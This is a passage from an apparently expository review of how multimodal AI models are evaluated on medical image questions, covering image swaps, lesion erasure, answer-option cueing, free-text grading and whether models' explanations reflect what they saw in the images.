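*ModaLens* reports a score above chance with little sign of image use. It includes 427 four-option items with swapped images, each scored against the new key. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.7%, still far above the 25% expected by chance, but the answer changed in only 6.8% of cases. A model that names the same organ for both images is right on one of them if either shows that organ. Accuracy did not fall on anatomy questions, but it fell by 65 points on disease questions.

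The cause of GPT-5's 32-point drop is unclear. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may differ in difficulty. A journal quiz tends to use striking pictures, and an image search may return less typical ones. The newer models may also have been trained on the NEJM images with their answers, which would raise only the original scores. GPT-4o's small rise suggests that the new images were not harder for every model, but this is weak evidence because there were so few items.

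Two of the printed examples together contain six replacement images, and the five models answered 15 of the 30 resulting questions wrong. Only five of the wrong answers repeated the diagnosis that fitted the original image. All five models identified a replacement image of a cerebral aneurysm as Paget disease, a bone disorder that was the correct answer for neither the original image nor the replacement. These errors look more like the result of misreading or an ambiguous image than of repeating a remembered answer.

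A replacement image that shows the original disease would help separate the explanations. If GPT-5 recognises a different photograph of erythema migrans as easily as the first, unfamiliar images are not the main problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* uses this kind of control with yes/no questions. The evaluators replaced each X-ray with one from another patient whose label for the finding was either the same or the opposite.

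Three open multimodal models changed 48–54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. They also changed 22–26% when it had the same label, and those changes were not responses to the finding in question. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% with opposite-label X-rays and 13.6% with same-label ones, so it was reacting to the new X-ray without following the finding. Without the same-label control, its 15.0% could have been mistaken for a small amount of image reading.

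The choice of answer key also affects how to interpret a swap. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with close lookalikes but kept the original key. A model that answers from the new image then loses marks, so a small drop suggests that it makes little use of the image. The small open models they tested lost at most 6.5 points on medical sets, compared with 48–61 on general ones. However, the researchers chose replacements that looked similar overall to the originals and had a different answer attached. If that answer belongs to another question, the new image may still support the original key.

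### Erasing only the finding

Swapping the image changes the patient, the camera and the background along with the disease. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to replace each lesion with artificial tissue, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. As a control, they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then asked nine commercial models yes/no questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

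The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were right on 83–89% of the images that still had their lesion. When the lesion was erased, they still reported it on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 219 images. They denied the finding or declined to decide 27–47 percentage points more often after an erasure than after a control edit. This difference is good evidence that the lesion area affected their answers, though often not decisively.

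When the team replaced the image with plain grey, no model reported a finding, so the question alone did not produce the false reports. The models may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on traces of the lesion that the software had missed. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images the team had edited, accepted only 20 of 36 erasures as free of the finding. The models reported the finding 43% of the time on those 20 images (95% interval 32–56%) and 65% of the time on the other 16. Incomplete erasure therefore explains some of the false reports, but probably not all.

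Training on edited images can improve the test result without improving performance on ordinary images. After Gurram and colleagues trained a small open model this way, its answers described only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames, each with one frame showing a polyp and one without, the model did no better than before training.

Erasure is harder to apply to items with five diagnoses. If an evaluator erases the rash from the photograph, none of the options fits the edited image, but the examinee must still choose a letter. Erythema migrans may even remain the best guess because the stem still includes the hiker's story. Replacing the image with one that fits a distractor avoids this problem, as long as the stem doesn't contradict the new image.

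### Arrows, labels and other marks

A model can use the image without recognising the disease in it. An arrow may point to the tick bite at the centre of the rash, or a caption inside the picture may name the diagnosis. A text-only filter can't detect either clue, because it removes the whole image. If the photograph were labelled "erythema migrans", the rash item would seem to depend entirely on its image.

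Wang and colleagues found arrows, boxes or other overlays in 4,970 of 13,940 images. To measure their effect, they removed marks from 200 images in which the mark pointed to evidence for the answer but was not part of the question. GPT-5.4 selected the cases, and an automated process edited only the marked area. Experts judged 45 of 46 sampled edits medically valid and had a minor concern about the other. Sixteen model configurations then answered the questions ten times with each version of the images.

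| Model | Change in accuracy after removing the marks, points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 |

These effects are small, and GPT-5.4 did equally well without the marks. An arrow shows where to look but not what the finding is, so a model that benefits from it may still have to recognise the disease. The help therefore matters much less when a test measures whether a model can name an abnormality someone has already located than when it measures whether the model can find one unaided.

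Words inside the image seldom give away the answer. Wang and colleagues found visible text in the images of 4,122 items and judged that it revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65. They could safely edit only 15 of these, because many of the others had labels that the question needed.

### Conclusions about one model and one item

If a single model scores higher on the filtered questions than random switching would predict, that is evidence that images helped it on questions it had missed without them. The score can't show how often the model uses images on ordinary questions, because the filter removes most of those. Swapping images can give a minimum for the share of questions on which the answer followed the image, as it did for GPT-5. But a swap can't show which part of the image the model used unless the evaluator changes only that part and adds a control edit.

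Conclusions about a single question need more evidence, because luck, difficulty and errors in the answer key all affect whether it remains after filtering. Running the model several times without the image can reduce the role of luck, but a clinician still has to check the answer key and judge whether the image is necessary.

A single changed answer after a swap is also weak evidence, because a model can change its answer between identical runs. If the model chooses B in all 20 runs with the erythema migrans photograph and C in all 20 with the ringworm one, the image determines its answer to that item. If it still chooses B after the swap, the evaluator can't tell from the letter whether the model ignored the new photograph, mistook ringworm for erythema migrans, or gave more weight to the hiker's story.

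## Choosing a diagnosis from a list and naming one unaided

Removing or swapping the image leaves the list of options in place. A doctor looking at a rash has no such list and must recall erythema migrans unaided, whereas answering a multiple-choice question only requires recognizing it among the options.

Positive cueing occurs when the list prompts a correct answer that the examinee would not have produced unaided. A student who would have written "ringworm" under the photograph sees "erythema migrans" among the options, remembers a lecture on Lyme disease and chooses it. Negative cueing occurs when a distractor draws the examinee away from a correct answer. A student who would have written "erythema migrans" sees "granuloma annulare" among the options and switches to it. The difference between scores with and without options shows only the net effect of positive and negative cueing.

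### Students with and without the list

Schuwirth and colleagues compared the two formats on matched content in 1996. They found multiple-choice questions modestly but consistently easier, according to the literature review in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). Some questions were harder in multiple-choice form, an effect Schuwirth and colleagues called negative cueing.

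Later studies found larger differences. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) had 266 medical students answer 15 questions in a few words, then answer them again with options. All 15 were easier with options. One question concerned a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only 42 students thought of testing for ketones. Of the other 224, 165 (74%) chose that test from the list, whereas about 45 would have chosen it by guessing blindly among five options.

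A larger follow-up from 2019, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, tested 1,417 volunteers at 20 British medical schools on 50 questions. Scores were 21 percentage points higher when students were given answer options. Of the students who got a question wrong unaided, an average of 42.7% then chose the correct answer from the options (95% interval 36.8–48.6%), more than twice the 20% expected from random guessing.

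In both studies, however, the students saw the options only on their second reading of each question, so some may have thought of a better answer because they read the question again. Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Very-short-answer questions*, randomly assigned 299 students to answer either with the options first or without them first, and the gap was smaller in the group that saw the options first. The true size of the gap remains uncertain, because those students could remember answers from the list when they took the unaided version.

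Mee and colleagues avoided the problem by never showing anyone the same question twice. They removed the options from 100 questions written for the US licensing examination and put both versions of each question in a real internal medicine examination. Each student received four of the questions, two in each format, assigned at random. On the 71 questions the team could score, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

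Lucky guesses explain very little of this 15-point gap. On average, only 1% of students chose the least popular distractor. Blind guessers would have chosen it as often as any other option, so blind guessing can have added only about one point to the score. Most of the gap probably comes from students recognising the answer or ruling out the alternatives.

Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without answer options. Mee and colleagues found no clear sign that these questions had one very tempting distractor, which is the usual explanation. Some of the 13 may be due to chance, since about 176 students answered each version and the difference for a single question has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

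The 15-point figure also excludes 29 questions that three doctors judged too ambiguous without a list. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is a fair question when the options are five laboratory tests, but it has many defensible answers when no options are given. For these questions, the examinee can see from the list what kind of answer the examiner wants.

*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of six cohorts from three studies, found no significant difference between students' scores on the two formats. Students scored significantly lower on short answers only after the team excluded one study, which had found the opposite and whose investigators had marked the answers by hand. The paper's discussion describes the difference as persisting after this exclusion, but it was not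 significant before.

### Splitting a drop of 20 points

Suppose a model answers 100 five-option items and gets 80 right. When it answers the same items without seeing the options, a marker accepts only 60 of its answers. This drop does not show that the list supplied a quarter of the model's correct answers.

A clinician first rereads the 40 rejected answers and finds six that are medically equivalent to the key, such as "Lyme disease" for erythema migrans. Stricter marking therefore accounts for six points of the drop, and the model can name 66 of the diagnoses unaided. Under the formula for blind guessing, a score of 80% implies that the model identified 75 diagnoses from the list and made five correct guesses. Of the other 14 points of the drop, five therefore come from guessing and nine from diagnoses that the model could identify only with the list.

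| Source of the 20-point drop | If the model guesses blindly | If it can always rule out two distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Lost lucky guesses | 5 | 10 |
| Lost cueing | 9 | 4 |
| Stricter marking | 6 | 6 |

The split between luck and cueing depends on how the model guesses, and ruling out distractors is also help from the list. The nine points are a net figure. If distractors had drawn the model away from three diagnoses it could name, it would have had to recognise about 13 others to reach 80. Finding the affected items requires comparing the two versions item by item, preferably over several runs.

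### Radiology without a list

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested unaided diagnosis on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The models received the same prompt for every case, which asked for the single most specific diagnosis in one line. The prompt contained no case history or answer options, so its wording could not point to the answer. Experts who did not know whose answers they were marking gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partly correct answer and 0 otherwise.

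| Reader | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The models in the table date from 2025. The team's later update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reports a score of 57% for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases.

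It is uncertain whether Gemini 3.0 Pro's 57% exceeds the trainees' score, because the published trainee scores are inconsistent. Datta and colleagues report an overall trainee score of 45%, but their scores by type of scan (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. The same calculation gives the radiologists about 87% instead of the reported 83%, but it reproduces the overall scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro roughly equalled the trainees.

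The case selection also helped the radiologists. The two who chose the cases kept only those that both had encountered in the previous five years and whose images showed one clear diagnosis. The 83% therefore shows that experts can solve these cases without a list, but it doesn't measure how often they are right in daily work.

RadLE can't show how much a list of diagnoses would have helped, because nobody answered its cases with one. GPT-5 scored 66% on the 175 five-option NEJM items that require the image, more than twice its RadLE score, but the RadLE cases may be harder.

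RadLE 2.0, the 200-case radiology benchmark mentioned earlier, is this test's successor. The Decoder reports that human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The scores reflect confidence as well as accuracy. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model could score about 760 by getting 38% of the cases right with full confidence and saying "I don't know" to the rest, or by answering every case with full confidence and getting 69% right.

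### The same written cases in both formats

Direct comparisons of the two formats in AI models come mostly from cases without images. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, gave two models 162 written cases, once with up to ten options and once with none. The paper lists the errors by question number, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of cueing:

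| Model | Right with options | Right without options | Right only with options | Right only without options | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 140 | 131 | 14 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 147 | 144 | 11 | 8 | 7 |

The net drops are 5.5 and 1.8 percentage points, and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.65). But Gemini 3 Pro's result changed on 19 cases, so a small net drop can result from many changes that partly cancel out. Cueing doesn't explain all of these changes, because answers vary between runs and each model answered each version only once.

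Clinicians judged that 17 of the 18 unaided answers marked wrong for Gemini 3 Pro were medically reasonable but differed from the key. The model got only three fewer cases right unaided than when choosing from a list, so stricter marking of the unaided answers could easily account for the drop.

The two versions also differed in their instructions. The prompt with options asked for the most likely answer, while the prompt without them asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternatives, even though some questions were about treatment or statistics. Both models ran inside Perplexity, an AI search service, and typically cited fifteen or more sources per answer when given no options, so they may have looked up information or even found the published questions.

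Earlier models lost much more accuracy when the answer options were removed. Johri and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with CRAFT-MD, a framework for evaluating clinical conversations. Its accuracy on written case summaries fell from 82% with four options to just under 49% without them. Singh and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of examination questions with and without options, and found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 lost an average of 39 points without them. Newer models may be better at recalling diagnoses, but the smaller drops in 2026 don't establish this because the studies used different questions and graders.

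In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of answer options on text questions and found that accuracy fell with each added distractor. On licensing-style questions, the largest Qwen 2.5 model lost 7 points when a second distractor was added and another 4 with the third. Negative cueing could explain these losses, but so could guessing. Blind guessers would lose 17 and 8 points at the same steps, because their chance of being right falls from a half to a third and then to a quarter. A model that guessed on a little under half of the questions would lose about as much as Qwen did, even if no distractor drew it away from an answer it knew.

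### Marking answers in free text

A program can score an answer letter by comparing it with the key, but scoring a written diagnosis takes medical judgement. A doctor who writes "Lyme disease" under the photograph of erythema migrans has identified the illness and would choose the right treatment, yet a program that requires an exact match would reject the answer. It would also reject "erythema chronicum migrans", an older name for the same rash, and any misspelling. A program that accepted answers resembling the key could accept wrong ones, such as "erythema multiforme", a different disease that shares a word with the key.

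"Lyme disease" is a good answer in a test of diagnosis, but in a test of recognising the rash by sight, a strict marker might want the name of the rash. Before marking, examiners have to decide which kind of answer to accept and how specific it has to be.

People can mark very short answers quickly and consistently. When Sam and colleagues asked 266 students to interpret a heart tracing, the students gave 19 different answers, and the examiners accepted seven as versions of "pericarditis". The examiners marked each distinct answer once, which took at most two minutes per question. In the trial by Mee and colleagues, four trained markers scored every answer, and a panel of doctors settled disagreements. Each pair of markers agreed on 98% of answers on average. That figure excludes the 29 most ambiguous questions, and it falls to 95% if each distinct answer counts only once. A language model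 trained on some of the marked answers also agreed with the human scores 98% of the time.

Whole paragraphs of medical advice need a different method. The usual one is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. *MedRealMM*, a set of real online consultations by Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), gives positive weights to desirable content and negative weights to unsafe or unsupported statements:

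score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

For the rash, a rubric might give 10 points for suspecting Lyme disease, 5 for advising prompt treatment and −8 for calling the rash harmless. A reply that mentions Lyme disease but calls the rash harmless would get 10 − 8 = 2 of the 15 possible points, or 13%. A reply with a negative total scores zero.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the replies. To check its grading, Zhou and colleagues had two other models and a panel of physicians grade Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 cases. Agreement between the physicians and each model was 0.81–0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.87–0.89. The physicians gave an average score of 59.5%, while the three models gave 49.3–52.7%. Most of the disagreement was about whether a reply had met a positive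 criterion. A free-text score therefore depends on who grades it, and the difference of seven to ten points between the physicians and the models that graded the replies is larger than the gaps between many models' scores.

### Images in real consultations

MedRealMM also tests whether models use images without a list of answers to choose from. Its 5,620 cases come from JD Health, a Chinese internet hospital where patients write to doctors and upload pictures. Zhou and colleagues cut each conversation just before one of the doctor's replies and asked 19 models to write that reply.

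The images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points. These models scored between 23 and 35 with text alone, and the best reached about 50 with images. A model that ignored the images would have gained nothing, so these models did use them. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models often don't need the image to answer examination questions correctly, because a model can rely on the text when it is sufficient and use the image when it isn't.

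The size of the gain depends partly on how the team selected the cases. An AI model kept only the moments in a conversation when the patient's images were clinically necessary, and physicians agreed with its choice in 199 of 200 sampled cases. The gain would probably be smaller across all consultations. The uploads also include laboratory reports and prescriptions, and a model can gain points by reading the text in these. As in the Japanese examinations, where charts mattered far more than photographs, a large gain from images doesn't necessarily mean that a model can interpret a rash or an X-ray. Medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points.

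The replies that the hospital's doctors had sent scored higher overall than those of any model. The best Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did, but they also made more of the errors that the rubrics penalise. The scoring may favour both the Claude models and the doctors, because Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and revised the rubrics, starting from the doctors' own replies, although physicians then reviewed the criteria. On a separate sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7% and the original replies scored 50.3%. Physicians with ample time and access to reference works scored 60.1%.

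### The level of scores and the ranking of examinees

An examination can still rank students when a list of options inflates their scores, if the list helps everyone about equally. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, argues from a review of the literature that the two formats measure essentially the same thing. Mee and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They correlated success on each question with students' scores on the rest of the examination, which was all multiple-choice. The average correlation was 0.19 for the short-answer versions and 0.18 for the versions with options. If naming a diagnosis took a very different ability from choosing one, the short-answer versions should have correlated less well with multiple-choice scores.

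Schuwirth and colleagues had also found almost identical reliability, 0.88 for short answers and 0.87 for multiple choice. In the trial by Mee and colleagues, students needed 105 seconds per short-answer question and 83 per multiple-choice question, so an examination of fixed length can include more multiple-choice questions.

Evidence on the other side comes from *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026), which analysed six examinations at Leiden that contained both formats. Among 902 first-year students, short-answer scores explained 61–67% of the variation in average grades, depending on the year, compared with 44–58% for multiple-choice scores. Short-answer scores explained more even though most of the grades came from courses that relied mainly on multiple-choice questions.

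Part of this advantage, though, comes from how it was measured. The average grades included the grade from the examination itself, and the short-answer scores had more influence on that grade because they usually varied more between students. The two formats also covered different questions. Mee and colleagues suggest that short answers may also separate students slightly better because they are harder. Harder questions often do this when most students find the test easy, and in the paper's simulation the added difficulty alone could explain the small difference observed.

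Among similar students, then, the format changes the scores much more than the ranking. The same may be true of similar models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly tied on the 175 NEJM items, which had answer options, and on RadLE, which did not, with o3 a few points behind on both. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from only three models and the two tests used different cases.

Comparisons between people and models are less reliable, because the answer options may not help both equally. On FreeMedQA, removing the options lowered people's scores by about 22 points and the models' scores by 39. With the same drops, a model that leads a group of students by ten points with options would trail them by about seven without options.

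## Whether the explanation behind a correct letter is sound

An examinee who chooses or writes the right diagnosis may still have misread the image. An explanation gives a grader three more things to check: the description of the image, the medical facts recalled, and the reasoning that connects them to the answer. Any of these can be wrong even when the letter is correct.

### How a false description can end in the right letter

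On the rash item, a sound explanation would go as follows: the image shows a smooth red ring with a paler area inside; ringworm usually has a scaly edge and erythema migrans usually doesn't; so the smooth ring fits erythema migrans better. Each explanation below has one fault and still ends in B.

| Faulty part | What the examinee writes | Why the answer is still B |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The rash is a cluster of small blisters | The hiker's story points to Lyme disease anyway |
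| Recall | Mosquitoes transmit Lyme disease | The examinee has recognised the rash |
| Reasoning | The rash is a ring, so it must be erythema migrans | The conclusion is true, although ringworm also forms rings |

Two errors can also combine to produce the correct letter. An examinee might wrongly describe the edge as scaly, wrongly recall that erythema migrans is scaly, and correctly infer B from these two false statements. A marker who checked only the logic would miss both errors.

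### Nine physicians check GPT-4V

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a model from 2023. The study gave GPT-4V 207 items from the NEJM Image Challenge and asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, each in its own section.

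Nine physicians, one for each group of specialties, first answered the items. Without references they chose the correct letter on 77.8% of them, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4V, a difference that was not statistically significant. With references the physicians reached 95.2%, but GPT-4V could not search the web. GPT-4V was right on 36 of the 46 items that the physicians had missed without references.

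The physicians then rated each section of GPT-4V's explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the official answer and explanation in front of them. Of the 169 explanations that ended in the right letter, 35.5% had a fault in at least one section:

| Section | Faulty, among right answers | Approximate number | Agreement between two raters (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% | 46 | 0.47 |
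| Recall of knowledge | 8.9% | 15 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 21 | 0.70 |
| At least one section | 35.5% | 60 | Not reported |

The 60 explanations had 82 faults across the three sections, so between 11 and 22 of the explanations had more than one. Subtracting these 60 from the 169 correct answers leaves 109 items with both the right letter and a fully sound explanation. That is about 53% of the 207 items, well below the 81.6% score from exact matching.

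The faults varied in seriousness. On one item, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence but failed to recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. On an item about an eye disorder, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar condition.

Much of the 35.5% may consist of small omissions. Jin and colleagues counted "partially correct" sections as faulty, and their guidelines used that label for descriptions that missed only minor details. They also prompted GPT-4V to be concise, which makes omissions more likely.

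One physician rated each item, so the figures also depend on individual judgement. The kappas in the table come from a second set of ratings on the 34 general internal medicine items. If two raters each found fault with 27% of the descriptions and agreed at a kappa of 0.47, each would accept about four in ten of the descriptions the other faulted.

Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more items correctly also found more faults in explanations with right answers (a rank correlation of 0.92). Less knowledgeable raters may therefore have missed some faults, although nine raters working on different items can't establish this. Jin and colleagues did not rate the physicians' own explanations, so it is unknown how far the physicians' 77.8% would fall under the same rule.

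### Later ratings by clinicians

Another study seems more favourable to GPT-4V, at least on the questions it answered correctly. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4V's explanations with experts' for 150 image questions from AMBOSS. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student judged the explanations without knowing who had written which. On the 95 questions that GPT-4V answered correctly, the judges preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. On the 55 it answered wrongly, they preferred the expert's 47 times and never preferred GPT-4V's.

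This doesn't contradict the 35.5%, because a reader can like an explanation that contains a false detail. Yang and colleagues looked for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers, 42 of which involved a misunderstanding of the image. But they found that 15 of the 95 right answers lacked an adequate interpretation of the image. The one-sided result on wrong answers is unsurprising, because the two explanations argued for different diagnoses and the judges could often work out which was right.

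Ratings of newer models' explanations vary widely with the task. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed explanations of electrocardiogram images from a heart attack detection test. They judged 2 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 12 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 fully correct, and more than half of each model's explanations completely incorrect. These figures cover explanations in general, so they can't be compared directly with the rate of faulty explanations behind right answers.

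Results on the Japanese radiology board examination show more progress. In an early test reported in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, radiologists rated GPT-4 Turbo's responses lower when the model had received the images than when it had not. By late 2025, according to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, few of Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of findings received unfavourable ratings. GPT-5.1, from the same period, was still not significantly more accurate with the images than without them.

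### Scoring each step

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations one step at a time on MedThinkVQA, whose 720 test cases come from a peer-reviewed collection of radiology teaching cases. GPT-5-mini splits each explanation into short steps. GPT-5 then compares each step with the experts' notes on the case, decides whether it is true and whether it is critical to the diagnosis, and labels the type of any error. Unlike a rating for a whole section, this method shows how many steps are wrong and whether the diagnosis depends on them.

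GPT-5's own explanations gave these results:

| GPT-5's final answer | Steps | Wrong steps | Critical steps | Wrong critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,903 | 15.2% | 1,264 | 4.1% |
| Wrong | 2,522 | 36.4% | 520 | 25.0% |

When the answer was right, the errors were mostly in statements that the diagnosis didn't depend on. Even when the answer was wrong, three quarters of the critical steps were true. The two rows differ partly because an explanation of a wrong answer normally includes a wrong conclusion.

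An error rate looks much better when counted per step than per explanation. GPT-5 wrote about nine steps per case. If each step had a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only 23% of nine-step explanations would be free of errors. The true share would be higher if errors cluster in difficult cases, as they probably do, but an error rate of 15% per step is no better than one of 35.5% per explanation.

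GPT-5 was grading its own work and was told to mark a step false only if it was clearly wrong. Two medical experts checked 202 steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.82) and fairly closely with GPT-5 (0.84 and 0.70), so the automatic grading seems reasonably reliable on this material.

GPT-5's most common problem was misreading images, as it had been for GPT-4V. Misread images accounted for about 63% of its wrong steps, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Reasoning errors were involved in 28% of the wrong steps behind right answers and 45% of those behind wrong answers.

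*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) reports a different pattern. Two neurologists assigned one main cause to each of 100 wrong answers about neurological cases. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning, 27% to misread images, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge. The labeling methods may explain some of the difference, since GPT-5 could give one step several labels, while the neurologists had to choose one per answer.

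*OpenMedReason* scores a model's image description, recalled knowledge and reasoning separately, using a checklist drawn from a reference explanation. A model gets credit for the checklist statements it makes correctly. In the blank-image test described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash lost 24% of its accuracy but 42% of its explanation score. Its score for recalled knowledge fell by 25%, and its scores for image description and reasoning fell by about half.

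Removing the image reduced letter accuracy less than it reduced the quality of the explanations. Some of this gap is expected, because lucky guesses raise accuracy much more than they raise the checklist score. More surprisingly, Gemini 3 Flash kept about half of its score for describing images it had not received. Some checklist points, such as the type of scan or the organ, can be inferred from the question, so a correct description does not prove that the model read the image.

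GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and checklists in *OpenMedReason* and graded the replies, although a second AI grader ranked the models in the same order. Fluent writing can also mislead an AI grader. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect false statements about medical images. Adding a clinician's rationale lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, from 0.67 to 0.57, largely because it accepted more false statements. Rationales written by AI had no consistent effect. Comparing each step with expert notes, as Yao and colleagues do, should make an AI grader less likely to be misled by fluent writing.

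### Asking for reasoning before the answer

Asking models for written reasoning has had mixed effects on accuracy, though it might be expected to raise accuracy if the reasoning helps a model reach its answer. Step-by-step prompting lowered most models' accuracy in the tests by Gu and colleagues. The exception was o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Giving o3 more reasoning effort on another image set brought only small and inconsistent gains.

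Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. They tested seven models on five medical image sets, and average accuracy was lower with step-by-step reasoning for all seven, by 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast and up to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. They suggest that the model describes the image wrongly early on and then reasons from that description instead of returning to the image.

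To test this, they gave the models image descriptions written by a stronger model. On one radiology set, Qwen3-VL had scored 5.8 points lower with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers, and the descriptions reduced the gap to 0.8. This fits the explanation, but direct answers also improved by 10 points, so the descriptions may have made the questions easy enough for the method to matter less. The two prompts also asked for different answer formats, so marking may account for some of the original gap.

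Models with a built-in reasoning mode usually do better with it on. On MedThinkVQA, the mode raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49.9% to 54.9% and GPT-5-mini's from 33.2% to 39.7%. The gains were small or unstable for the Qwen3-VL models, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model could do much worse with the mode on. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, by 7 to 9.5 points, when Yao and colleagues had it write image descriptions or summaries and then added them to the prompt. With the experts' summaries, its accuracy rose by 42 points, though a radiologist's summary of the findings can come close to stating the diagnosis.

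These changes are some evidence that what a model writes, or reads in its prompt, affects its answer.

### Does a flawed explanation show that the model didn't interpret the image?

Gu and colleagues also read models' explanations by hand. They found right answers justified with features that weren't in the image, misreadings that later steps reinforced, and orderly steps that did not lead to the answer. They infer that correct answers may come from matching patterns instead of reasoning. They give examples but no counts, so the audit can't show how common these failures are.

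The inference assumes that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In at least some of the published examples, GPT-5 answered first and wrote the explanation only when asked for one. A model could recognise erythema migrans from the photograph, answer B, and then describe the rash incorrectly, even though its answer came from the image.

People also give explanations that may not reflect how they reached an answer. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and, when asked why, list the textbook features, whether or not they prompted the recognition. If the dermatologist mentions a pale centre that this patient's rash doesn't have, that error would not by itself show that the diagnosis was a guess. The comparison has limits, because the dermatologist has a record of diagnosing patients without a list of options, and a benchmark score does not provide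 such a record for a model.

In other cases the critics' interpretation is more plausible. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave the same answer after the evaluators changed the image, and justified it with image descriptions that contradicted each other. A model that describes whatever would justify its answer has probably chosen the answer first. Neither explanation would have revealed this problem without the other for comparison.

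A sound explanation, like a correct letter, doesn't prove that the model used the photograph to reach its answer. A model that chooses B because of the hiker's story can add that the photograph shows an expanding red ring, since most published photographs of erythema migrans do. Models readily supply such details, even for images they weren't given. A detail that the diagnosis doesn't predict, such as a small scab to the left of the ring's centre, is better evidence. A model that repeatedly gets such details right has read at least that much of the photograph, but it may still have chosen the letter for another reason.

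A false explanation can mislead a doctor who uses it to check an answer, even when the answer is correct. If a correct diagnosis comes with an invented finding, the doctor could reject the diagnosis or record the finding in the patient's notes.

### Evidence that would link the explanation to the answer

A more direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on closed questions from VQA-RAD, most of them yes/no. The model first wrote its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. The researchers put the edited text back as if the model had just written it and had the model give its answer.

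In 73.5% of cases, LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edited text implied, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its medical content changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the changed detail. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%.

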